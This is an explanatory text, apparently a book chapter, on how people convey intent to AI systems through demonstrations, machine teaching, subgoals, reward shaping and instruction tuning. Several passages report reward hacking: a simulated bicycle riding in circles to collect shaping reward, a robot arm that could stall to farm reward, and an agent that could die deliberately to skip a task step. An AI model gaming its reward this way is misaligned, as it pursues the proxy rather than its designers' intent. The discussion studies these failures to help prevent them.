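- A demonstration compares the best trajectory with others from the same starting point, so no number of demonstrations directly ranks two inferior trajectories.
- A correction compares two trajectories from the same starting point, so it cannot rank trajectories that start in different places.
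- A stop compares a trajectory with a halted version of itself, so it involves only the features found along that trajectory.

The proofs also assume that at least one of the missing rankings does not already follow from the others.

The reversal may have little practical effect. Larian and colleagues tested budgets from one to 20 queries, and by their volume measurements, demonstrations left the smallest region at every budget. They describe a crossover at 15 to 20 queries, but comparisons only came close to demonstrations there. Counting queries favours demonstrations, however, if a demonstration takes longer to give than a comparison. *MAVRL* (2026), a method for training on several types of feedback at once, uses 64 comparisons and only one demonstration in its grid-world experiments.

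Skalse and colleagues point out that whether the remaining ambiguity matters also depends on what the learned reward function is for. A robot that only ever needs the best route through one building doesn't need to rank the inferior routes unless someone blocks the best one.

Larian and colleagues' next result applies to all four types. If a second environment allows differences between trajectories that the first cannot produce, even unlimited feedback from the first will fail to eliminate some wrong reward function that feedback from the second could rule out. In the box problem, for example, if size and redness always differ by the same amount in the first environment, the learner can separate them only with feedback from a second environment that has a large blue box and a small red one.

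To check how common this is, the researchers sampled 200 layouts of a six-square grid and gave the learner every optimal demonstration in each. The remaining region of possible weights was thin in some layouts and much larger in others.

They then designed a teaching method that selects the environments that add the most new inequalities, then the most useful feedback within them. They tested it on 50 grids, holding out ten. With any of the four types of feedback, the learner had zero regret on the held-out grids, while the same number of randomly chosen queries left substantially more regret. For demonstrations, the method used about five environments on average across this test and a second one, compared with six for random teaching. Choosing the right environments and queries therefore mattered more than using many environments.

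In the second test, which added lava, random emergency stops worked better than random comparisons. The stops tended to come just before the robot entered the lava, but two randomly chosen trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched it.

This method requires a teacher who knows the true reward and how each training environment works. The whole analysis also assumes that the learner knows which features matter. For the lava grids, the researchers specified four features (distance to the goal, being on lava, being next to lava and each step taken), so the learner only had to find four weights. In practice, this list would come from an expert's concepts. If it left out "next to lava", the learner could not represent a penalty for walking along the lava's edge, no matter how much feedback it got.

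### Explaining and demonstrating

Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, tested what happens when a teacher and a learner perceive different things. They analysed 164 pairs of people playing a game in which the learner steered a robot to collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points. Circles were worth something, triangles nothing and squares less than nothing, and the colour determined how much. After each of ten rounds, the teacher either sent chat messages or replayed the round as a demonstration. Some teachers could see the shapes and colours that the learner saw, while others saw only the point values. The learners' average scores were:

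| Teaching method | Teacher saw shapes and colours | Teacher saw only point values |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstration | 98 | 105 |

People who played without a teacher also averaged 59, so explanations from teachers who could not see the shapes and colours barely helped. These teachers described positions instead, saying, for example, that the top left corner was best, which didn't help in later rounds. Demonstrations worked about equally well in both conditions, because the learner could watch which objects the teacher collected and interpret those choices using what she herself could see.

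When explanations worked, they were more precise than demonstrations. Only learners whose teachers used chat and shared their view gave enough weight to the most valuable combination, such as pink circles. Learners who watched demonstrations learned that circles were good but often missed how much the colour mattered. The messages went only one way, so learners could not ask what a teacher meant. A learner that can ask questions might lose less from an unclear explanation.

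Simulations in *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (Yu, Goodman and Mu, 2023) suggest that language has a larger advantage on harder tasks. Pairs of neural networks, a teacher and a student, learned to play a similar game using messages made of arbitrary symbols. Students did better on new games after seeing demonstrations when there were three colours and three shapes, but better after receiving messages when there were four to six of each. When the teacher had trained on only 5 percent of the possible games, students scored no better than chance with demonstrations but well above chance with messages. In the run that the researchers analysed, this teacher used only two different messages, so each must have stood for a broad generalisation.

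The students learned more from five-symbol messages than from sets of five demonstrations, even though there were only billions of possible messages and hundreds of billions of possible sets. The number of possible signals therefore doesn't explain the advantage of messages. However, each teacher and student trained together and so developed a shared grounding, which the people who chatted without seeing the same shapes and colours didn't have.

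### Showing versus doing

A demonstration also tells the learner more when the demonstrator is trying to teach. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, work first presented in 2016, give the example of teaching someone the concept of even numbers. The sets {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} both fit the concept, but the first could easily suggest "the number two". A good teacher chooses examples that rule out the likely misunderstandings. In their model, the probability that a teacher shows trajectory j to convey reward function R is proportional to

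P(the learner infers R after seeing j)^α

where α measures how consistently the teacher picks the most helpful trajectory.

In their first experiment, 59 people moved to one of three goals on a grid. Half were told only to reach the goal, and the others had to show a partner where it was. For two of the goals, the researchers counted how often people took a route that made the destination clear early. Over three trials per goal, people showing a partner did this 1.8 times on average, and people only doing the task did it about once.

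The second experiment used coloured tiles, some of which were safe and some of which carried a penalty. People doing the task took efficient routes, while people demonstrating it went out of their way to step on several kinds of safe tile and sometimes looped back over them. The demonstrators revisited squares 1.4 times on average, compared with 0.1 times for people just doing the task.

Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of routes to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm. It recovered the true rewards more accurately from the routes people took to show the task, even though it assumed that people were only doing the task. Developers who want a system to infer a reward function therefore have a reason to ask experts to teach the task instead of recording them at work. But a system that copies behaviour directly could also learn the detours and loops.

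## Teaching with concepts and lessons

Machine teaching began as the mathematical study of how few well-chosen examples a teacher needs to convey a concept, such as {2, 18, 202} for even numbers. *Manipulating Predictions over Discrete Inputs in Machine Teaching* (2024) traces it to work by Goldman and Kearns in 1995. The term later also came to mean a practical method in which an expert builds an AI system by breaking a task into concepts and lessons.

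### The smallest set of examples

Suppose the accountancy firm wants a partner to sign any letter about a large penalty, and the system has to learn the threshold for "large", which lies between £0 and £1,000. Each example is a penalty labelled "partner" or "no partner".

If the system learns from past letters whose penalties are spread evenly over the range, it needs roughly 1,000 letters to find the threshold to within about £1. If it can choose which penalties to ask about, it can halve the remaining range each time by asking about the midpoint, so ten questions are enough. A teacher who knows that the threshold is £500 needs only two examples, a £499 penalty with no partner and a £500 penalty with one.

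*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) introduces the subject with a threshold like this one. The teaching dimension is the size of the smallest set of examples that teaches a given learner a given target, and here it is two. Two yes-or-no labels carry at most two bits, but identifying one of 1,000 thresholds takes about ten. The rest of the information comes from the teacher's choice of which penalties to show.

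The best examples depend on the learner. A support vector machine, a standard kind of classifier, puts its boundary halfway between the nearest examples with different labels, so £400 and £600 would teach it the £500 threshold just as well. A learner that accepts any threshold consistent with its examples could end up anywhere between the two. With more features the boundary becomes a hyperplane, but two points can still teach it to a support vector machine if the hyperplane bisects the line between them at a right angle. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) works out the teaching dimension for this learner and two other common ones.

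A teacher may also accept a slightly wrong result to save effort. *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (2013) has the teacher choose the set of examples D that minimises

error of the learner after seeing D + effort of teaching D

All of this assumes that the teacher knows the target exactly and understands how the learner will respond. An adviser who knew the threshold that precisely could type it in. People also don't seem to teach this way by instinct. *Unlearn What You Have Learned* (2018) reports that, in an earlier experiment, human teachers tended to start with easy examples and move on to harder ones. The easiest penalties to judge, such as £5 and £990, give the system very little information about where the threshold is.

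### Building a model out of concepts

The practical version of machine teaching starts with experts who cannot state the target exactly. Simard and colleagues compare the learning algorithm to a compiler, which turns a programmer's code into something a computer can run. The expert supplies labels, features and concepts, and the algorithm turns them into a working model. The expert shouldn't need to know which algorithm it is. Simard and colleagues accept that the model will always perform somewhat worse than it would if a specialist tuned the algorithm by hand.

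When the model makes mistakes, the expert can label more examples or add a feature. More labels bring the model closer to the best it can do with its current features, while a new feature lets it make distinctions it couldn't make before. For example, if nothing in the letter system's input separates a penalty that is certain to apply from one that the tax office may waive, the system can't learn the difference from more labelled letters.

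Simard and colleagues base their analogy with programming partly on an informal survey. They asked dozens of software engineers whether they could write the game Tetris, and whether they could do it in a month. All said yes to the first question, and answers to the second ranged from "I think so" to asking why it would take more than two days. Tetris has far more possible screens than anyone could examine, but the researchers argue that the engineers were confident because they knew how to split the game into modules for scoring, movement, display and so on. A handful of machine learning experts were much less sure that they could teach a computer to recognise kitchen utensils in a month.

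The comparison is not quite fair to the machine learning experts, because Tetris has explicit rules and nobody can write down rules for what a fork looks like. Neural networks learn to recognise objects like forks from large collections of images, without anyone decomposing the concept. Decomposition is more likely to work where experts already follow explicit steps and limits, as engineers do when running industrial machinery.

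### Bonsai and the Inkling language

Bonsai was a startup that applied machine teaching to industrial control. In O'Reilly's *Machine learning needs machine teaching*, its chief executive, Mark Hammond, says he wanted chemical and mechanical engineers to describe what to teach while software handled the learning. According to Microsoft's *How people's expertise makes AI even more powerful* (2019), he had once worked in a neuroscience laboratory at Yale, where he saw scientists train animals step by step. In the same article, Hammond argued that a reinforcement learning system with no guidance explores at random and often never finds a solution.

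Microsoft acquired the company in 2018 and launched its product as a cloud service, Project Bonsai, in May 2020, according to Microsoft's *AnyLogic and Project Bonsai help companies teach machines*. Customers described their task in a language named Inkling and supplied a simulation of their equipment. The platform then picked a learning algorithm and trained a controller, which Microsoft called a "brain".

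Microsoft's *Moab Tutorial 1* goes through a short Inkling program for a device that balances a ball on a plate by tilting it. The program has these parts:

- The state lists what the controller can observe, which is the ball's position and velocity in two directions.
- The action lists what it can do, which is to set the plate's tilt in two directions.
- A concept called MoveToCenter names the skill to learn. It takes in the state and returns an action.
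- The goal has two lines. An "avoid" line rules out positions more than 80 percent of the way from the centre to the edge, and a "drive" line tells the controller to bring the ball close to the centre quickly and keep it there.
- A lesson sets the range of starting conditions. The ball starts anywhere up to half the plate's radius from the centre in each direction, moving very slowly, with the plate nearly level.

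The platform runs many copies of the simulator, and the controller learns by trial and error how to tilt the plate to satisfy both lines of the goal, with no instructions from the engineer on how to do it. Microsoft expected most of the improvement in the first 100,000 to 200,000 steps. The same pattern works for other equipment, such as a storage tank in another Microsoft example, where the goal is to bring the liquid to a target level and avoid an overflow.

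The "avoid" line conveys in a few words what would take many comparisons between clips to establish. But nothing in this program discourages the controller from constantly jerking the plate back and forth, so an engineer worried about motor wear has to add a line that does.

The choice of lesson affected how well the controller worked outside the simulator. In Microsoft's *Moab Tutorial 2*, the first controller works on the real device but reacts slowly, and a push easily sends the ball off the plate. The tutorial addresses this with a harder lesson in which the ball starts further out and faster, and its radius and shell thickness vary by up to 20 percent either way. This technique, domain randomisation, prepares the controller for distribution shift by making training more varied. It helps only with the kinds of variation the engineer thinks to include.

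An Inkling program may be short, but Microsoft's *Bonsai Learning Modules*, a training course for partner companies, describes a typical customer project as lasting six months. The course warns that even a carefully planned solution seldom works at the first attempt. The customer also needs an accurate simulation of the real equipment.

Microsoft shut Bonsai down in 2023, according to Greener's *Microsoft Shuts Down Industrial Metaverse AI Projects*. Earlier that year, in February, CoinDesk's *Microsoft Disbands Industrial Metaverse Project* (2023) relayed a report that Microsoft had laid off a team of 100 people, formed four months before, because it wanted projects that would earn money sooner. Most of the team came from Project Bonsai, according to Blockworks' *Microsoft Culls Metaverse Team It Created 4 Months Ago* (2023), which also mentioned a report that Hammond and his co-founder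 Keen Browne had lost their jobs. Microsoft declined to discuss staffing and said that customers would see no change in their support. The reported reason was commercial, so the closure is weak evidence about whether the teaching method worked.

### Concept networks

Balancing a ball needs only one concept. For harder tasks, a group at Bonsai connected several of them into a concept network, which Gudimella, Story and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation with Concept Networks*, built from three types of concept:

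- Control concepts produce the machine's actions. Engineers can train one by reinforcement learning, write it by hand or take it from an earlier project.
- Selector concepts choose which concept acts next.
- Transformation concepts convert the input into a more useful form, for example by turning a camera image into the name of an object.

After a selector chooses a concept, it chooses again only when that concept finishes or has to stop. If it chose again at every step, one concept could keep undoing another's progress.

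Each learned control concept has its own reward function and receives only the information it needs. In the test task, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a block and stack it on a cube. The concept that positions the hand around the block earned reward for bringing the fingers close to the block and lining them up with it. It didn't receive the cube's position, so it couldn't learn a spurious dependence on that position, even if the cube had always stood on the same side of the block in training. Gudimella and colleagues did not present this as a safeguard against misgeneralization, but it follows from the design.

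Separate rewards also give the engineers more chances to make a mistake. In training for the lifting concept, the arm earned points at each step for gripping the block and raising it, so it might have earned more by holding the block just below the target height until time ran out than by finishing. The engineers prevented this by making the bonus for finishing larger than anything the arm could earn by waiting.

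### Validity regions

A control concept also has a validity region, the set of states in which it is allowed to run. For the lifting concept, this region was defined partly by an imaginary cylinder around the block's starting position. If the block leaves the cylinder, the concept stops and the selector has to choose something else. The selector also learns not to start a concept outside its region, because the concept does nothing there.

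During training, the regions save time by cutting off hopeless attempts. Gudimella and colleagues also wanted them to serve as a safety measure during deployment, because a learned policy can behave unpredictably in states it has never explored. Engineers can leave a margin for error by setting a narrower region for the real machine than for training.

This directly addresses only the distribution shifts that show up in the variables the engineers chose. If a region for the CoinRun agent listed only the agent's own position, moving the coin would not take the agent outside it, and the agent would still run past the coin. A validity region can stop a skill from running in unfamiliar places, but it does not test whether the skill pursues the right goal where it does run.

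### The 45-fold saving

The engineers first divided the stacking task into four parts: reach the block, grasp it, move to the cube and stack. The learning algorithm had trouble finding a single policy for grasping, so they split that part into orienting the hand and lifting the block. The final network had five control concepts. Two of them, which moved the arm from place to place, used inverse kinematics, a standard calculation of the joint angles that put a robot's hand where the engineer wants it. The other three needed training:

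| Part of the network | Source | Training samples |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the block, move to the cube | Calculation | None |
| Orient the hand | Learning | About 2–3 million |
| Lift the block | Learning | One run still failing at 7.5 million |
| Stack the block | Learning | About 2–3 million |
| Selector for the whole task | Learning | About 22,000 |

An earlier method, by Popov and colleagues, needed about one million samples to learn the full task. Dividing one million by 22,000 gives the 45-fold reduction that Gudimella and colleagues report. They saw no failures in 500 test episodes with the block and cube in varying positions and orientations. This result gives about 95 percent confidence that the true failure rate is below 0.6 percent, at least in the simulator and under the same conditions.

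The 22,000 samples cover only the selector, which had to learn what order to use skills that already worked. Training the orienting and stacking skills took another 4 to 6 million samples, not counting the lift. The selector therefore accounts for less than one percent of the training samples, and the whole network needed several times the million samples in the comparison.

The comparison is less lopsided than this suggests, because Popov and colleagues also started from trained skills. They used those skills to place the robot in promising situations while it learned one policy for everything, and their million samples also exclude the samples needed to train the skills. The 45-fold figure is therefore a reasonable comparison of two ways to combine already trained skills. It doesn't show that decomposition reduces the samples needed to learn the whole task by a factor of 45, though the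 paper's abstract could easily give that impression. A factory that already has the skills might see a reduction of this kind when using them in a new task, but one starting from nothing would not.

The trouble with grasping also shows that a decomposition reflects what an algorithm can easily learn as well as what people want. "Grasp the block" is a clear subgoal to a person. Splitting it in two made the task easier for that algorithm to learn but gave the robot no new information about intent. An expert's knowledge can even slow training. The engineers drew the cylinder tightly around the block to encourage a straight lift, and Gudimella and colleagues say this made a good policy harder to find.

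They also mention other limits. Together, the concepts must cover every situation, and the task fails if none of them can make progress. Each concept must finish in a state from which the next one can start. And since the engineers train the concepts separately, no concept can adjust to make another easier to carry out.

### How people break up what they know

Bonsai's engineers could revise their decomposition because they understood the robot and the algorithm. Simard and colleagues had hoped that people with no training in machine learning could do the same kind of work. In *Understanding and Supporting Knowledge Decomposition for Machine Teaching*, Ng, Suh and Ramos observed such people teaching a learner to classify text documents. They studied what types of knowledge the participants taught, how the participants came up with it and where they had difficulty. They call identifying and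 expressing this knowledge "knowledge decomposition", a process that machine teaching depends on but that had received little attention.

A related project tried not to restrict what teachers could express. In *Do Machine Teachers Dream of Algorithms?*, Ramos, Ng and colleagues (2020) gave subject experts ordinary office materials instead of software and had people play the learning system. The teachers offered much more than labels, and they judged the learner by more than whether its predictions were correct.

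The setup probably made the teachers more expressive than they would be with real software. A human playing a learning system can understand a vague remark or a half-finished explanation, and a teacher who knows this may not bother to be precise. Ramos and colleagues count the choice of language, as well as the choice of what to say, as part of knowledge decomposition. An engineer using Inkling had to fit everything she knew into states, actions, goals and lessons. If she knew that a machine "sounds wrong" shortly before it jams, she could use this only if the state included a measurement of the sound. Similarly, the accountancy adviser can recognise a letter with a cold tone, but someone would have to find a way to measure coldness before a system could use it as a feature.

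### Whether the order of lessons changes what a system learns

*On educating machines* (2019) describes making learning more efficient as the typical goal of curricula in machine learning. The idea of starting small goes back at least to a 1993 experiment by Jeffrey Elman, recounted in *Machine Education* (Abbass, Elsawah and colleagues, 2020). Elman taught a network an artificial language by gradually increasing the network's memory while keeping the complexity of its input constant.

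Abbass and colleagues define a curriculum more broadly. A designer turns a person's intent and a task into a set of skills and measurable goals, then writes a syllabus consisting of lessons, a plan for delivering them, tests along the way and final tests. The learner receives the lessons but not the intent itself, and the tests check only the goals that the designer wrote down. If she lost part of the intent in the first step, the learner could pass every test without having learned that part.

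Changing the order of lessons is different from changing their content. The second Moab tutorial changed the content by adding faster starts and different balls. Reordering the original CoinRun levels would not help distinguish "get the coin" from "go right".

The order of feedback cannot affect what some learners conclude. A learner that discards every reward function inconsistent with its feedback ends up with the same set in any order. A learner that updates probabilities by Bayes' rule multiplies the same numbers in a different order and gets the same product. Order can matter if the learner forgets, or if it settles on an early answer and has trouble revising it.

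*Unlearn What You Have Learned* models human learners whose memory of earlier examples decays exponentially. If each new lesson halved the weight of the previous ones, the first of five lessons would count one-sixteenth as much as the last.

The order of teaching could also matter because a learner can consider only a limited number of ideas. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) makes this conjecture about people. Suppose a learner knows nine concepts and must define a new one by combining five of them, in order and with repeats allowed. There are 9⁵, or 59,049, possible combinations. If the learner first acquires a useful tenth concept, the definition may need only three parts, which leaves 10³, or 1,000. Someone who can consider a few thousand possibilities would probably find the right definition in the second case but might settle for a wrong one in the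 first. Even with identical examples, then, the order would affect how accurate the learner becomes as well as how quickly it learns. Neural networks don't search through definitions in this way, so the conjecture may not apply to them.

The closest evidence for AI systems comes from Brown and Young's maze agents, which kept pursuing their first goals after a second stage of training. Early lessons can therefore have a lasting effect on an agent's goals, and a designer who starts with an easy substitute for the real goal risks having the agent keep pursuing the substitute. However, Brown and Young changed the target between the stages, so their result doesn't show how teaching the same lessons in a different order would affect an agent.

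## Teaching with subgoals

A subgoal marks an intermediate point in a task without changing the task itself, whereas a lesson changes what the learner practises on. Subgoals help most when reward comes only at the end of a long task, because random exploration may never reach that reward. In a concept network, the selector had to learn which skill to use next, but an expert can also make that choice.

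### An expert who names the next step

Le, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, divide the learner into two levels. The upper level picks a subgoal, and the lower level picks the actions that reach it. To leave a building, for example, the upper level might choose "go to the elevator", then "take the elevator down", then "walk out". After each attempt, the expert does the following:

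1. She checks whether the learner completed the whole task. If it did, she has nothing more to do.
2. If it failed, she names the right subgoal at each point where the learner chose one.
3. She goes through the learner's subgoals in order and checks whether it reached each one. Where it chose correctly but fell short, she labels the right action at every step of that part.
4. She stops at the first wrong subgoal, because everything after it happened somewhere the learner should not have been.

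Le and colleagues count each check and each label as one unit of expert effort. Suppose a task has ten subgoals of ten actions each. Without subgoals, the expert labels all 100 actions after a failed attempt. With them, she labels the ten subgoals, makes ten checks and labels the ten actions in the part that went wrong, for a total of 30 units. The researchers prove that their upper limit on total teaching effort with subgoals is at most 30% of their limit without them, leaving aside the first check, which both methods need. With only five actions per subgoal, that figure rises to 50%.

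The experiments used mazes of 16 rooms with lava between them, where the subgoals were the four neighbouring rooms and the final target. The learner solved nearly all unfamiliar mazes after fewer than 1,000 training attempts, and it needed fewer expert labels than the other imitation methods. The expert was a program that computed the best route, so the experiments counted labels and did not measure human time.

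In a second experiment, the expert supplied only subgoals, and the lower level learned by trial and error. The task was the first room of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, which takes more than 200 actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning often scores zero on it. The four subgoals were to reach the bottom of a stair, get a key, return to the stair and open a door. The agent learned the first three subgoals in 81 of 100 runs, but in almost half it failed to learn the fourth in the time allowed. The expert had to give the sequence once, along with a way to detect each subgoal, but didn't need to be able to play the game.

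A learner used for comparison had to discover when to pursue each subgoal. Even with only the first two subgoals, it did not master getting the key in any run. The order of the subgoals was therefore a large part of the expert's contribution.

The detectors were crude. Each one reported success when at least 30 percent of the pixels in a small rectangle around a landmark changed, so anything else that changed those pixels would also have counted. The researchers also had to limit the agent to one life, because otherwise it could have taken the key and then skipped the walk back by dying and restarting near the stair.

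### Names without definitions

Andreas, Klein and Levine (2016), in *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches*, asked whether a learner needs detectors. A policy sketch is an ordered list of subgoal names. In their crafting game, the sketch for making a plank is "get wood, use toolshed", and for making a stick it is "get wood, use workbench". The learner gets no definition of wood and no signal when it has collected some.

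The learner trains a small network for each subgoal name and uses the "get wood" network in every task whose sketch contains that name. Each network controls when the next one takes over. The learner is rewarded only for finishing the whole task, so the "get wood" network improves by doing something that helps whether the next step is the toolshed or the workbench. The learner works out what each name means from this overlap between tasks. Training starts with short sketches and moves to longer ones as the learner succeeds.

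The percentages below show how often each method completed tasks in the crafting game. The new tasks were making a bed and making an axe, which the researchers held out of training for those tests:

| Method | All ten tasks | New tasks, with a sketch | New tasks, no sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network per name | 89% | 77% | 76% |
| One shared network that reads the sketch | 49% | 1% | – |
| One network per task | 44% | – | 1% |
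| Learner that finds its own subtasks | 47% | – | 42% |

The shared network received the same sketches but could hardly use them on new tasks, so the gain came from building the names into the learner's structure as well as from the information in them.

The new tasks also tested distribution shift on a small scale. In the eight training tasks, "get grass" always came first, but it came third in the bed task. If the 77 percent is an average over the two new tasks, the learner must have made the bed at least 54 percent of the time, even if it always succeeded at the other task.

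The ten sketches contain only 32 entries drawn from eight names, so writing them is far less work than labelling actions, although Andreas and colleagues did not time anyone doing it. But the method needs several tasks that share steps, and a reward that correctly marks success in each task.

### A reward written as stages

A reward machine makes the stages part of the reward function. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) give the example of an agent that has to bring coffee to an office. In the first stage, the agent has no coffee. Picking some up moves the machine to the second stage, where reaching the office earns the agent one point and ends the task. Stepping on a decoration at either stage ends the task with no reward.

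The expert supplies the stages, the events that connect them, the rewards and a labelling function that detects the events. The learner still has to work out how to move. Unlike a sketch, a reward machine can leave the order of steps open, so the learner can collect iron and wood for a bridge in either order. It can also forbid things, as it does with the decorations.

Because it can inspect the machine, the learner can use one experience to learn about several stages. If it wanders into the office without coffee, it can calculate that the same move would have earned a point in the second stage, so it learns the way to the office before it finds any coffee. In 60 runs on four office tasks, a learner using this method learned the best behaviour much faster than one that knew only its current stage.

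Toro Icarte and colleagues also tried training a separate skill for each move between stages. Learning was often faster at first but tended to settle on worse behaviour, because each skill reached its own subgoal as quickly as possible. The coffee skill went to the nearest coffee machine even when using another would have made the whole trip to the office shorter. A simulated cheetah that had to run back and forth between two points sprinted to each point and overshot it, completing about six laps while the method that reused experience completed nine. Separate skills worked best when the task was to run straight through a series of markers, since the fastest way to each marker was also close to the fastest way to the finish.

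### The bicycle that rode in circles

The cheetah loses a few laps by hurrying to each subgoal, but rewarding progress can stop a learner from finishing at all. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They first rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. In a passage quoted in Klassen's (2016) *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they report that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. It earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost none on the rest.

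This is reward hacking, since the agent scored well on the reward it was given. Adding the extra rewards, a technique known as reward shaping, was meant to help the agent find the best policy, but it changed which policy was best.

Klassen reduces the problem to four positions in a row with the goal after the last. The agent loses one point for each move, except the move into the goal, which earns 100. If every move forward also earns a bonus of three points, a step forward nets two points and a step back loses one, so the agent gains a point each time it goes back and forth. With no discount on later rewards, it can earn more by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal.

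### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proposed a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a potential Φ(s), a number that can represent progress, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is the term, with γ as the discount, that Skalse and colleagues include among the differences that comparisons can't detect.

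In the bicycle example, let γ be one, the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal have a potential of 9. Moving from the first position to the second adds three points, and moving back subtracts three. The additions cancel, so the round trip costs two points, as it did before anyone added shaping:

| Behaviour | Original reward | Three points for each forward move | Potential-based shaping |
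|---|---|---|---|
| One round trip between two positions | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| Ten round trips, then to the goal | 77 | 116 | 86 |

Every route to the goal gains the same nine points in the last column, so the direct route remains 20 points better than the one with detours. With a discount factor γ, a round trip from A to B and back adds γΦ(B) − Φ(A) + γ[γΦ(A) − Φ(B)], which equals γ²Φ(A) − Φ(A). B's potential cancels, so raising it cannot make the detour more attractive.

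By the theorem, the same policies are best with and without the added reward. This is because shaping lowers the long-run value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), which leaves their ranking unchanged. Ng and colleagues also prove that no other form of added reward guarantees this unless the designer knows more about the task.

A potential can easily include subgoals. In one experiment, an agent on a grid had to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. One potential was −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where n is the number of flags collected and t is a rough estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal directly. If t is 40, the potential starts at −36 and rises by eight with each flag. The state records which flags the agent has, so the agent can't get the increase for the same flag twice.

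### What the theorem leaves open

Under the theorem, the best policy for the original reward stays the best, even if that reward is wrong. Suppose the accountancy firm rewards its system for every letter sent, and the adviser adds checking the penalty as a subgoal through a potential. If skipping the check earns more under the original reward, the best policy will still skip it. A subgoal added this way therefore can't add to the intent that the original reward expresses. If the adviser wants the check for its own sake, she has to put it in the reward, for example by writing a reward machine that gives reward only for letters whose penalty has been checked.

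Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, potential-based shaping has the same effect as starting the learner with different estimates of how good each state is. The shaping guides where the learner looks first. It would not have separated the two goals in CoinRun either, because in every training level a potential that rose as the agent approached the coin would also have risen as the agent went right.

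Shaping can also produce odd rewards along the way. Toro Icarte and colleagues computed potentials automatically for the coffee task, and their agent received 0.9 points for breaking a decoration before it had any coffee. The theorem requires every final state to have the same potential, so they couldn't give this bad ending a lower one. The best policy is still to deliver the coffee, but an agent in the middle of training may not have learned that yet. In their experiments, shaping helped most learners in grid tasks but didn't help in tasks with continuous movement.

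Engineers often do without the guarantee. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a 2023 study of humanoid robots, most of the successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on direct shaping, which rewards the robot at each step for being in a good state rather than for improving.

### Subtask labels in current robot models

Many recent robots learn mainly by imitation, so subgoals serve as instructions rather than earning rewards. *π0.5* (2025) describes a household robot model from the company Physical Intelligence. Annotators split its recorded multi-step tasks into subtasks and described each in words. Given the command "clean the bedroom", the model first writes a subtask, such as "pick up pillow", then chooses movements based on that text and its camera images. It doesn't use the original command when choosing movements, so any part of the request that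 the subtask omits can't affect them.

Experts also guided the robot through tasks by choosing one subtask command after another, which gave the model demonstrations of good choices. These demonstrations made up only about 11 percent of the high-level training examples for mobile robots, but the model did significantly worse without them. As in Montezuma's Revenge, knowing which step came next helped even when the learner already had the skills.

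The full model also consistently made progress on cleaning tasks in three real homes that it had not seen in training. Subtask labels were not the only reason, because performance generally improved as the researchers increased the number of training locations from three to 104, and fell when they left out the other sources of data.

The company's later model can take live guidance on an unfamiliar task. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin et al., 2026) describes a person coaching a robot step by step to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. The coaching then becomes training data for a high-level policy that gives the same kind of instructions without the person. Because an instruction like "open the fridge door" does not specify how to grip the handle, the robot also receives generated pictures of what its cameras should see once it has completed the step.

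An AI model can now supply some of the subgoals, with mixed results. *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) compares subgoals from an oracle with those from Anthropic's Fable 5, for robots trained on both the overall goal and the current subgoal. On the RoboCasa 365 benchmark, the robots succeeded about 42 percent of the time with the oracle and 40 percent with Fable 5. Choosing the right subgoal mattered more on BEHAVIOR-1K, where the robots made 9 percent of the possible progress through the subgoals with Fable 5 and only 15 percent even with the oracle.

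*CoachSI* (2026) uses an AI coach only during training. The coach looks through the robot's cameras and picks the first unfinished step from a list. The system keeps the successful attempts, replaces the step-by-step instructions with the overall task instruction, and trains the robot on the result. In one example, before this training, the robot stalled after the first subgoal when working alone. Afterward, it finished the task without the coach in a scene it had not seen before.

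## Written instructions and procedures for language models

Coaching a robot step by step works only if the robot already connects words like "open the fridge door" with the right behaviour. Language models learn many of these connections through instruction tuning, in which people write instructions and good answers, and developers train the model to imitate the answers. For the accountancy firm, one example might pair "Remind this client that her return is two weeks late" with a letter the adviser wrote.

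The model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Instruction tuning adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce

loss = −Σ log P(next token of the adviser's letter | the instruction and the letter so far)

The loss on a 100-token letter is 69 if the model gives each token a probability of 50 percent, and about 11 if it gives each token 90 percent. Each example pairs a sentence with a demonstration, so the model also learns which behaviour goes with which sentence.

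### Demonstrations and comparisons in InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used demonstrations and comparisons in the same project. They started with OpenAI's GPT-3, which had learned only to predict text, and hired about 40 contractors. The resulting model, InstructGPT, went through three stages:

| Stage | What the contractors supplied | Training prompts |
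|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Written answers | 12,725 |
| Fitting a reward model | Rankings of four to nine answers | 33,207 |
| Reinforcement learning | Nothing | 31,144 |

A ranking of four answers yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so the second stage produced roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons. Pairs from the same ranking are not independent, so they carry less information than the same number of separate comparisons could. Nine answers have 362,880 possible orders, so a full ranking conveys at most 18.5 bits, while 36 independent comparisons could convey up to 36. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from all the rankings, the reward model overfitted, meaning it matched the training data too closely to predict new choices well. They solved this by processing all the pairs from each ranking together.

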